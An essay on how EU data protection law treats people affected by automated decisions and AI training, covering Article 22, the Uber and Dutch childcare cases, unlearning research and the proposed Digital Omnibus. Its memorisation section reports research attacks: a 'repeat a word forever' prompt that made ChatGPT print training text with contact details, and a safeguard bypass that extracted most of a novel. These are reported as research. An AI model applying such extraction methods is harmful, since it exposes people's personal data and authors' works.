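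"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to a bank. If the bank refuses 970 of them, the case looks like SCHUFA's. If it refuses only 600, because its staff also weigh savings and job history, the score is much less clearly a decision. A high score need not guarantee a loan for the score to count as a decision, since the Court relied on what happened to people whose scores were too low.

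Oddly, the legal status of a score therefore depends on what the buyer does with it. The same score can count as a decision when the agency sells it to a bank that automatically refuses applicants based on it, but only as information when the bank barely looks at it. An agency has to find out how its customers use its scores to know its own obligations.

The reasoning extends to a longer chain, in which a data broker sells records to a scoring company and that company sells a score to the bank.

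| Firm | What it does | Does it make an Article 22 decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Data broker | Sells address histories and shopping records | Probably not, because it does not evaluate the applicant |
| Score seller | Estimates her chance of default | Yes, if the bank draws strongly on the score |
| Bank | Refuses applicants below a cut-off | Yes, if nobody meaningfully reviews the refusal |

The score seller and the bank can thus both make a decision about the same loan. If the broker sells a label such as "likely to miss payments" and the score seller gives nearly everyone with that label a failing score, the label would largely determine the bank's refusal. The CJEU's worry about gaps in protection would then apply to the broker too, though this is an inference from the ruling, which concerned only two firms.

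### The official who approves everything

If a benefits official approves all 400 of the recommendations a system gives her each day, the decisions may still be solely automated under Article 22, even though she formally makes them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's defence that people reviewed its automated decisions about drivers, finding that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of March 2025, as PPC Land describes it, would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when warranted.

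An official who approves every recommendation a system makes may still be reviewing them carefully, because they may all be sound. A better test than her approval rate would be to put some plainly wrong recommendations in her queue and see whether she catches them. It would also help to know how long she spends on each file, whether she sees anything besides the recommendation, and whether disagreeing gets her into trouble.

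In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros after finding that the company's software made decisions about drivers without even token human review. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, summarises the decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, the software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. According to the EDPB, Uber has since stopped the violations.

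The case began when a human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, CNIL. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

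Uber disputes part of this. Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber said it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. If people did review the permanent deactivations, whether Article 22 applies depends on whether their review was meaningful. For the suspensions, it depends on whether a short loss of income is significant enough. The regulator is more convincing on the second point, at least for drivers who depend on the platform for their living.

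Uber also called the fine disproportionate, noting that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year of the period and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers the practice affected. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover; the legal maximum is 4 per cent. Uber has appealed, and the EDPB reported on 8 October 2026 that there was no final judicial decision.

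### People whom a system passes over

Some people affected by a system's decision never receive a refusal. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. The applicant ranked 312th is never rejected and hears nothing.

An applicant ranked below the top fifty is still a decision subject. The employer decided how to treat her by combining a ranking with a limit on how far the recruiter reads. The recruiter reviews the top fifty carefully but never opens her file, so she gets no human review. Her case is close to the recruitment example in recital 71, and it also fits the reasoning in SCHUFA, because her place in the ranking all but determines the result. The employer could reply that the recruiter was free to read further, but the strength of that reply depends on how often recruiters read past fifty.

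She might not have got the job anyway. That affects how much she lost, but Article 22 does not require her to prove that a human would have chosen her.

It is harder to say whether a system has decided about a person who never sees an advertisement. If an advertising system holds a profile of her, compares her with other people and shows the advertisement to them instead, it has selected against her. If she was not online that day, the system did not assess her, and she is at most an affected party. Even when the system has selected against her, Article 22 will usually not apply, because missing an advertisement for, say, shoes has no significant effect. Rijo concludes that Article 22 does not cover most ad delivery.

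A system that chooses who sees an advertisement for a job or a flat can also exclude people. If an employer lists the vacancy on a public website as well, a person who isn't shown the advertisement can still find it. But if the advertisement is the only way to learn of the vacancy, not showing it to her excludes her as effectively as ranking her low would. She is also much less likely to complain than a job applicant, who at least knows that she applied.

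### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settles the amount later. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to help choose which applications its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect, and gave new ones a risk score. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, with no information about why the scores were high.

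The model used Dutch nationality as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it. A low income also made selection more likely, as the newspaper *Trouw* reported in November 2021. The tax authority stopped using nationality as a risk indicator in 2018. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority announced a 2.75 million euro fine for unlawful and discriminatory processing of applicants' nationality, including its use in this model.

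A check could be ruinous for a family. The tax authority could stop payments while it investigated. If it found a missing document or an unpaid part of the childcare fee, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court supported this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also denied ordinary repayment plans to parents they classed as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

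The model was only one of the ways the tax authority selected parents for scrutiny. The authority also investigated whole childminding agencies, and in 2014 it stopped the benefits of about 300 families connected with a single agency. The totals for the scandal therefore include everyone the enforcement harmed, whether or not the model selected them. An early estimate was about 26,000 parents. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

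A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. By then it had promised each recognised parent at least 30,000 euros, and more to those who could show greater losses. Later measures cancelled parents' public debts and covered many of their private ones.

It is unclear whether Article 22 would have protected these parents. The model selected families to check, and officials then decided whether to reclaim the money. If officials had stopped payments to nearly every family the model selected, its score would resemble SCHUFA's and might count as a decision in itself. If the selection had led only to a fair check, it probably would not have affected families significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The tax authority might also have relied on the exception for decisions authorised by law, since recital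 71 mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. In any case, the GDPR has applied only since May 2018, after much of the damage was done.

More human involvement would not have been enough to protect the parents, since officials handled the files and judges upheld the rule that turned small errors into huge debts. The parents needed lawfully chosen features, a proportionate repayment rule, and someone willing to believe their evidence. Article 22 mainly addresses the last of these, through its safeguards for automated decisions.

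The case also shows that harm can spread beyond the decision subject. When the tax authority reclaimed a parent's benefit, the children lost household income and sometimes their childcare. The decision was about the parent's entitlement, so the more natural reading is that the parent was its subject and the children were third parties, although a lawyer could argue that a decision on childcare for a named child also concerns that child. The children were still data subjects, because their details were in the file. The Dutch government eventually gave them their own claim to compensation of 2,000 to 10,000 euros, depending on age, through a special scheme that did not require treating them as decision subjects.

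### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a wider amendment. The new text would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which a company may decide by automated means alone. PPC Land explains that it would also state that a company may do so even if a human could have made the decision.

This would mostly help companies that rely on the contract exception. A bank could no longer lose a case merely because its staff could have read loan applications themselves. Article 22 would also be harder to describe as a prohibition, although a decision that met none of the listed conditions would presumably still be unlawful. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the new text. That may be true, but Uber would still have had to meet one of the conditions.

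In March 2026, EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first draft in the Council appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. EDRi welcomed this, and in *The Digital Omnibus* it calls the article one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. The Council presidency continued to revise the text, for example in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, before the member states agreed their position in October. EDRi's assessment is therefore evidence about the early draft, not the agreed position. For now, the present Article 22 applies.

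Other critics want more protection than the existing article provides. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that a human check, or be able to review, every workplace decision made with an algorithm. Employers would also have to disclose whether each algorithm is advisory or decisive, and how much authority and what training the reviewers have. This information would make it easier to distinguish reviewers who assess decisions from those who approve everything.

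The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version of the rule. According to Rijo, UK law has permitted significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data. A British lender therefore no longer has to fit an ordinary automated refusal into one of the three exceptions, but a lender in the EU still does.

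## People whose data or labour trained the model

The Dutch tax authority trained its risk model on past applications for childcare benefit. The parents who filed them are training-data subjects. Unless they apply again, the model never scores them, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not protect them. Other people contribute to models without supplying personal data. A novel used for training may contain none, and a worker who labels photographs supplies judgements rather than facts about herself.

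### Four interests

| Interest | Example | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy in what the model retains | A model can reproduce the home address on someone's résumé | Leaving the résumé out, or making sure nobody can extract it |
| Credit or payment | An illustrator's pictures taught a model to draw | A licence fee or a named credit |
| Not contributing to a use one rejects | A pacifist's holiday photos helped train a targeting system | Exclusion from training, or a limit on the use |
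| Accurate representation | A bank's file lists a repaid loan as a default | Correcting the record before training |

One remedy rarely serves all four. A fee would compensate the illustrator, but it would not stop a model from revealing an address. Deleting a borrower's records protects her privacy, but if many people in her district do the same, the model may become less accurate for later applicants from there.

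### Scraped pages, creative work and paid labels

People usually do not know when a developer has scraped their data, meaning copied it automatically from websites. Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions, assembled from snapshots of the web taken between 2014 and 2022. They found credit card and passport numbers, and they estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. The dataset's curators had run software to blur faces, but it missed an estimated 100 million or more faces.

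People whose data is in the CommonPool dataset can search for it and ask for its removal, but they have to suspect it is there. Removal may also achieve little, because the curators publish a list of links to the images, and deleting a link does not delete copies that users have already downloaded. Someone who found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same type, asked for them to be removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

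Authors and artists are in a different position because they usually want an audience. Although a novelist has no secret to protect in a published book, she may want payment for its use and may object to helping build a product that competes with her.

Developers also pay workers for their judgement. In a common method, workers compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with about 40 contractors. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an untuned model more than 100 times its size. A single labeller can therefore influence a model far more than the writer of a typical web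 page.

Workers' pay varies widely. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, through a company called Sama, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Their labels helped train a filter that protects ChatGPT's users from such material. By contrast, the recruitment company Mercor said in October 2025 that it paid its experts, who include doctors and lawyers, more than $85 an hour on average.

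Labellers have mostly the same claims as any other worker, above all to decent pay and protection from harm. They may also have an interest in how the client uses their work, but they cannot act on it if the contractor hides who the client is. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt national rules under the Platform Work Directive, which makes it easier for people who find work through apps and websites to prove that they are employees. The directive covers work done in the EU, so it would not help labellers in Kenya.

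### What a record does to a model

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the software measures the model's error on a batch of records and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope of the error

Every record in a batch affects the slope of the loss, which determines how the parameters change. Other records then change the same parameters, so no parameter can be attributed to a single record.

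A record's influence is the difference between the model's parameters when trained with the record and when trained without it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) approximates this difference as (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × *g*, where *n* is the number of records, *g* is the slope of the error on the record in question, and *H* describes how sharply the average error curves around the trained parameters. Because of the factor 1/*n*, one record among a billion usually changes the parameters very little. An unusual record can change them more, because the model predicts it badly and *g* is large.

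A model has memorised a record if it can reproduce that record, not just the general pattern. Extraction means getting the model to output memorised text, for example by giving it the start of a passage and letting it continue.

A language model can't memorise all of its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text may run to tens of terabytes. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text appeared more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer.

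Fame makes a book easier to extract from a language model. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that they would produce exactly the next 50. An even chance is a demanding threshold because the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 per cent on average. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B met or exceeded it for 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, but for only 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey.

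Companies add filters to the models they sell, but the filters do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly 96 per cent of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced more than 70 per cent without a bypass. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all four and may have different rates.

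Models can also reveal personal details from their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and began to print training text. For about $200, they collected more than 10,000 memorised passages, some of which included real people's contact details. A failed attempt to extract data does not prove that the data can't be extracted, because a better prompt might have worked.

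### Taking a record out again

If a developer deletes a record, or even the whole dataset, the trained model's behaviour does not change, because its parameters are stored in a separate file. Similarly, if a teacher writes her pupils' average height on the board and then crosses one pupil off her list, the number on the board stays the same.

The teacher could at least correct her average by subtraction, but a neural network has no equivalent formula because each training step starts from the parameters left by the earlier steps. Removing one early record could therefore alter every later step.

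Full retraining removes a person's record from a model's training by starting again without it. Researchers judge other removal methods against it, but it is very expensive for a large model. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours of processor time. A company is unlikely to repeat that for one person, although it could collect requests and apply them all the next time it trains a model from scratch.

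*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed splitting the data into separate portions, called shards, and training a small model on each. The system combines the models' predictions by vote. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from a copy saved just before that data was used. On a dataset of purchases, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, but on a harder image task it was only 1.36 times as fast.

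The advantage shrinks as requests arrive. With 20 shards, a single request affects one model. Twenty requests from random people affect about 13 models on average, and a hundred affect nearly all of them. Each model is also trained on only a twentieth of the data, which makes it less accurate. This is a serious drawback for language models, whose abilities depend on training one network on a vast amount of text.

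Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it. A typical method trains the model to do worse on the text it should forget while keeping its performance on everything else. This takes little compute, but often hides the information without removing it.

Unlearning, which is meant to make a trained model forget particular data, can leave the information in the model's parameters. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports that models still had 21 per cent of the knowledge they should have lost after unlearning with methods that also protect general ability. When the researchers rounded the parameters to four bits each, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of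 the forgotten facts and tested them on unrelated ones from the same forgotten set. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy. Since nobody could work out the second group of facts from the first, the information must still have been in the parameters.

More thorough methods take nearly as much computation as retraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained a partly randomised copy of a model to imitate the version that had been through unlearning. The copy resisted relearning about as well as a retrained model, and training it took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. Keeping data out from the start looks more reliable. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data, and the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject.

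These experiments mostly concern whole topics. A single person's request raises another difficulty, because deleting her own page would not remove any details about her from pages that other people wrote.

#### When many members of a group withdraw

Deletion also affects people who did not ask for it. Suppose a bank has records of 200 earlier borrowers from a rural district, of whom 16, or 8 per cent, defaulted. The sampling error in that default rate is about 1.9 percentage points. If a random 150 of the borrowers have their records deleted, the error doubles to about 3.8 points, which is enough to push many sound applicants over a 10 per cent cut-off.

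Withdrawals are unlikely to be random. In the extreme case where all 150 people who withdrew had repaid their loans, the 16 defaulters would make up 32 per cent of those left, and the district would look like a very high risk.

*No Matter How You Slice It* (Koch and Soll, 2023) reports a related problem with shards. Splitting the data harms predictions for rare classes most, because each model is trained on so few examples of them. Removing data can also harm privacy. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini and colleagues removed the records that were easiest to attack and found that other, previously safe records became vulnerable.

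None of this is a good reason to refuse a deletion request. The district's borrowers do not owe the bank their records for the sake of their neighbours. But a bank that honours many requests should check its model's accuracy for the group afterwards, and it could offer to pay for replacement data.

### Does contributing give a claim over the model?

Suppose the bank licenses its credit model to a gambling company, which uses it to find customers who can afford to lose more. An earlier borrower whose records helped train the model is appalled and might object.

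1. The model works only because of records like hers.
2. The bank chose to use those records and profits from the result.
3. Someone who profits from another person's contribution owes that person something.
4. She did not choose to contribute, and money alone cannot settle the debt, because the bank has made her a participant in something she rejects.
5. So the bank owes her some influence over what the model does.

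Mushkani and colleagues make this type of argument when they cite society's role in producing the data as one ground for a right to AI.

The third premise is too broad, because a café that opens on a busy street profits from the pedestrians and owes them nothing. The premise becomes plausible if it covers only things the contributor was entitled to control, such as her financial records or a text whose copyright she holds.

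The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A timber merchant has no say over the houses people build with his planks, but he agreed to sell and could have turned a buyer away. The borrower had no such choice. She lost the chance to stay out, and the bank can restore it by excluding her records or by using them only for the purpose for which it collected them. Neither requires giving her a vote on how the model treats other people. Applicants and gamblers have a better claim to influence that, because the model affects them.

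The argument therefore supports a right to refuse, and perhaps a right for contributors to bargain together over terms, but it does not establish the fifth step.

#### One contribution is negligible

A model's general behaviour would usually be the same without any particular borrower's data, so a critic may object that even this is too much. The objection fails for memorised records, because a model that reveals one person's address harms her however many other records it learned from.

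On payment, the critic confuses the effect of leaving one person out with the value of what everyone supplied. Suppose three clinics hold data, and data from any two is enough to train a model worth 90, but data from only one is useless. Removing any single clinic doesn't reduce the model's value, so by the critic's measure each clinic contributed zero, and their contributions add up to zero even though the model is worth 90.

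*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) avoids this result with a method from game theory. The method averages the value each contributor adds on joining, across every order in which the contributors could have joined. In the example, the second clinic to join adds 90, and each clinic is second in a third of the orders, so each receives 30. With a billion contributors, the shares could still be tiny. That doesn't show that the group is owed nothing, but it is a practical argument for paying groups through a collecting society.

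#### Publishing implies consent

Posting something on the open web weakens a claim to secrecy, but it does not support the argument that the person has accepted any use by anyone. A person who put her résumé online in 2014 to find a job could hardly have agreed to its use in training an image generator. Often, the person whom data is about did not post it. Hong and colleagues distinguish that person from the uploader, such as a photographer's company that publishes a client's portrait. They criticise privacy laws that exempt "publicly available" information for ignoring such differences. The GDPR contains no general exemption for public data.

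The reply is stronger if a platform has clearly announced that it will train on posts and offered an easy way to refuse, and a person keeps posting publicly without refusing. Her silence is then some evidence of consent, although weaker evidence than a signature.

### What the law offers

In the EU, people whose personal data was used to train a model can use their ordinary rights under the GDPR. These rights were designed for databases, and most of them are poorly suited to trained models.

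| Remedy | What a person can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Information about who uses her data and why | A company that scraped the data can publish a general notice if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort |
| Objection | An end to the use of her data | She must give reasons from her own situation, and the company can refuse on compelling grounds |
| Access | A copy of her data | The company may be unable to find her in an unlabelled dataset, let alone in the parameters |
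| Erasure | Deletion of her record | The model stays the same unless the developer retrains it |
| Damages | Compensation | She must prove that she suffered damage |
| Order to delete the model | Removal of everything the model learned from her | It takes an authority or court, and cannot recall copies that others have downloaded |

The rights apply to the model itself only if it contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a large language model stores none. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) rejected such a general answer and told national authorities to assess each model separately. According to the EDPB's later summary (2025), a model can count as anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data used to create it, directly or through queries. The extraction results above make that hard to show for a large language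 model, though a small credit model might pass the test.

The same opinion dealt with the legal ground for training. A company needs one of six grounds to process personal data, such as consent or legitimate interest. To rely on legitimate interest, the company must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The EDPB accepted that training can pass this test. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* lists measures that can help a company pass, including limits on what it scrapes and an unconditional opt-out from the start.

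A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that if a developer breaks the law when training a model, the effect on later use depends on the circumstances. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) also noted that authorities can order the developer to erase the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the face-recognition algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. Such an order ends the use that people objected to, but it takes the model away from everyone who benefits from it, so authorities will probably reserve these orders for serious cases.

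#### Meta's users and the songwriters

In May 2025 a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The court refused. On a summary examination, it found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because Meta used only public posts, had told users in advance, and let them object or make their posts private. People who have no account but appear in a photo a friend posted are in a weaker position, because they got no notice in the app and had no setting to change.

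GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that memorising the lyrics in the model's parameters counted as copying them, even though the parameters are only numbers. The exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it permits copying for analysis and the model had kept the works. The court held OpenAI, not the users who wrote the prompts, responsible for the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

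A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its parameters did not store the photographs. Differences between the models and the evidence may partly explain the opposite conclusions, but the courts also disagree about what counts as storing a work. The Munich court's view is easier to reconcile with the extraction experiments, because if a short prompt reliably reproduces a song, it is odd to deny that the model contains it.

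The court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. A songwriter may therefore be able to stop a model from reproducing her lyrics accurately, but have no remedy under personality rights if it attributes altered lyrics to her.

#### What payment has been for

In June 2025 a US federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He did not extend the exception to the millions of pirated books the company had downloaded for a permanent library. Anthropic settled with authors and publishers for $1.5 billion. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026).

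The settlement pays roughly $3,100 for each of about 480,000 books, before legal fees, and the publisher often takes a share. Only books registered in time with the US Copyright Office qualified, which excluded many foreign authors. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The money settled a claim about piracy and was not a fee for authors' contribution to the models. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic would have owed authors nothing beyond the purchase price if it had bought and scanned every book.

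People with only a privacy claim can expect far less. The CJEU held in 2023 that a GDPR breach does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, but that even minor damage from a breach can. In a 2024 case about strangers scraping Facebook profiles, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that losing control of one's data can be damage and suggested that about 100 euros might be appropriate.

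### The proposed rule on training

The Council of the EU's negotiating position of October 2026, which is not law, would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR. The article would state that companies may process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Cornelißen explains that the balancing test would remain and that the right to object would apply whatever legal ground a company used.

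Sensitive data, such as health records, would be allowed in training data only if it was there incidentally. A company that found any would have to erase it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This fallback to filtering implies that erasing data from a trained model often fails.

The right to object is weaker than the one the Commission first proposed. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, describes the original plan as a bargain in which developers would get a clear legal basis and individuals could object unconditionally. A draft of May 2026 dropped both from the binding text. The legal basis later returned, but with only the ordinary right to object under Article 21. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that the reference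 to Article 21 was added after several countries lobbied for it. Europe's education unions complained in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that a leaked September draft had also removed an exclusion for children.

#### The case for it

Supporters want certainty because developers already rely on legitimate interest, but the EDPB's case-by-case approach leaves them to guess how each national authority will weigh the competing interests. Barczentewicz argues that legislators should settle this themselves, and that developers who train on web-scale data practically cannot avoid collecting some sensitive information. Relying on consent would be no easier, since a developer cannot ask everyone who appears in billions of web pages.

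They also make an economic case. Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the whole package would reduce compliance costs and help innovation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Aura Salla, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. She also wants to bring European data into trade talks, so that American firms would have to pay to use it. That would recognise the value of contributions, but her suggestion does not include passing the money on to the contributors.

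#### The case against it

noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy organisation that Max Schrems founded, calls the text "digital expropriation". It objects that the rule would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and data they entered decades ago. The supposed safeguards add nothing, in noyb's view, because the right to object and the duty to take protective measures would apply without being mentioned. noyb also expects the main winners to be large American companies, since most European firms have neither as much data nor as much capital.

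Some governments share parts of this criticism. Stroebele Romero reports that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a technology-specific rule in an otherwise technology-neutral law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position, although Germany's objections were largely about other parts of the package. Many compliance professionals also object. Kitson (2026) reports in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* that, in a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64 per cent opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent.

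#### How much would change?

noyb goes too far in claiming that companies' interests would automatically prevail, because the balancing test stays. But if the test stays as it is, the new article achieves little. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called such a provision unnecessary for roughly that reason. Its effect would depend on whether courts took it as a signal to favour developers. ETUCE fears exactly this, and the fear is reasonable, since legislators seldom add an article in order to change nothing.

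noyb is right about the safeguards, and their weakness matters more for AI than for an ordinary database. A customer who objects to a mailing list can get off it at any time. Someone who objects after training can keep her data out of the next model, but approximate unlearning may not get it out of the present one. A right to object protects her properly only if she learns of the plan before training starts and can refuse without giving reasons. Meta's users had that chance in 2025. The people in CommonPool did not, and Article 88bis would not give it to them.

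## People a model infers things about from others' data

A person who objects before training can keep her own records out of a model, but the model may still make accurate predictions about her. Suppose a woman has never borrowed money, has no social media accounts and refuses every request for her data, while her sister, colleagues and neighbours have all shared theirs. When she applies for a mortgage, the bank needs little more than her address and occupation to group her with people whose records it already has.

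A woman about whom a model infers things only from other people's data is not a training-data subject. She becomes a decision subject if a bank uses its estimate about her to decide on her application. If an advertising company only keeps a guess about her income, she is a third party, although EU law makes her a data subject once the company attaches the guess to her name. Economists use the term "data externality" for the effect in which one person's sharing changes what a company knows about someone who had no part in the exchange.

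### How much one person reveals about another

Suppose a trait, such as how readily someone spends money, is scaled so that the population has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and here it measures a company's uncertainty. Suppose also that two sisters' values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. If the company learns that the elder sister's value is *x*, its best guess for the younger is *r* × *x*. The younger sister's value is that guess plus an independent remainder. Across many such pairs, the guesses have a variance of *r*² and the younger sisters' values have a variance of 1, so the remainder has a variance of 1 − *r*².

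At *r* = 0.8, 36 per cent of the variance remains, and the range that contains the younger sister's value 95 per cent of the time shrinks from 1.96 on either side of the guess to about 1.18. At *r* = 0.3, 91 per cent of the variance remains, so data about one weakly similar acquaintance reveals very little about a person.

Data from many acquaintances can reveal a lot about a person, even if each is only weakly similar to her. If *k* acquaintances each have correlation *r* with her and correlation *s* with one another, the variance left unexplained is 1 − *kr*² / (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*). With *r* = 0.5, it falls as follows.

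| Acquaintances who share | Variance left if *s* = 0.25 | Variance left if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, the acquaintances resemble one another only because they all resemble her, so each one's data adds new information about her. In the right-hand column, they are a close circle and resemble one another as much as they resemble her. Each additional person's data therefore mostly repeats what earlier data revealed, and half the uncertainty about her remains however many of them share. Her own refusal to share does not affect any number in the table.

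### How sharing lowers the price of privacy

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents an economic model in which one user's data reveals information about others. A platform offers each user a price for her data, which consists of her trait plus random noise with a variance of 1. "Leaked information" about a user is the reduction in the variance of the platform's error in estimating her trait. Her own data alone leaks 0.5. A neighbour's data alone leaks *r*²/2 about her, where *r* is the correlation between their traits, so a correlation of 0.8 leaks 0.32. The platform values each unit of leaked information at 1, and each user loses *v* for each unit leaked about her.

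Suppose there are two users with a correlation of 0.8, and *v* is 2 for both. Information about them costs them twice what it is worth to the platform, so the best outcome is that neither sells. The platform can buy from both anyway:

1. A user who sold alone would leak 0.5 about herself, so she would want a price of at least 1.
2. If her neighbour sells, 0.32 leaks whatever she does, and she loses 0.64.
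3. Selling her own data then leaks only about 0.275 more, so she accepts a price of 0.55.
4. The neighbour is in the same position, so the platform gets both users' data for 1.10.

The platform gains information worth 1.19 and makes a profit of 0.09 after paying each user 0.55. Each user loses privacy worth 1.19. At these prices, neither user would sell if she expected the other to refuse, so they could protect themselves by refusing together. The model assumes that the platform gets the outcome it prefers, which is plausible when the users are a million strangers. At a correlation of 0.9, the platform would pay less for both users' data than for one user's data alone.

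People often give their data away for almost nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the price may be low only because others have already revealed most of what there was to protect. Low prices therefore don't support the conclusion, drawn by some economists, that people care little about privacy.

The person who sells no data does worst. If she values her privacy highly (*v* = 10) and her neighbour, who values privacy little (*v* = 0.5), sells, she loses 3.2 despite refusing every offer, while the neighbour and the platform together gain 0.57. Closing the market would leave the three better off in total. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that closing a data market can also raise total welfare more generally when people who value privacy highly are correlated with people who do not, and they find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem.

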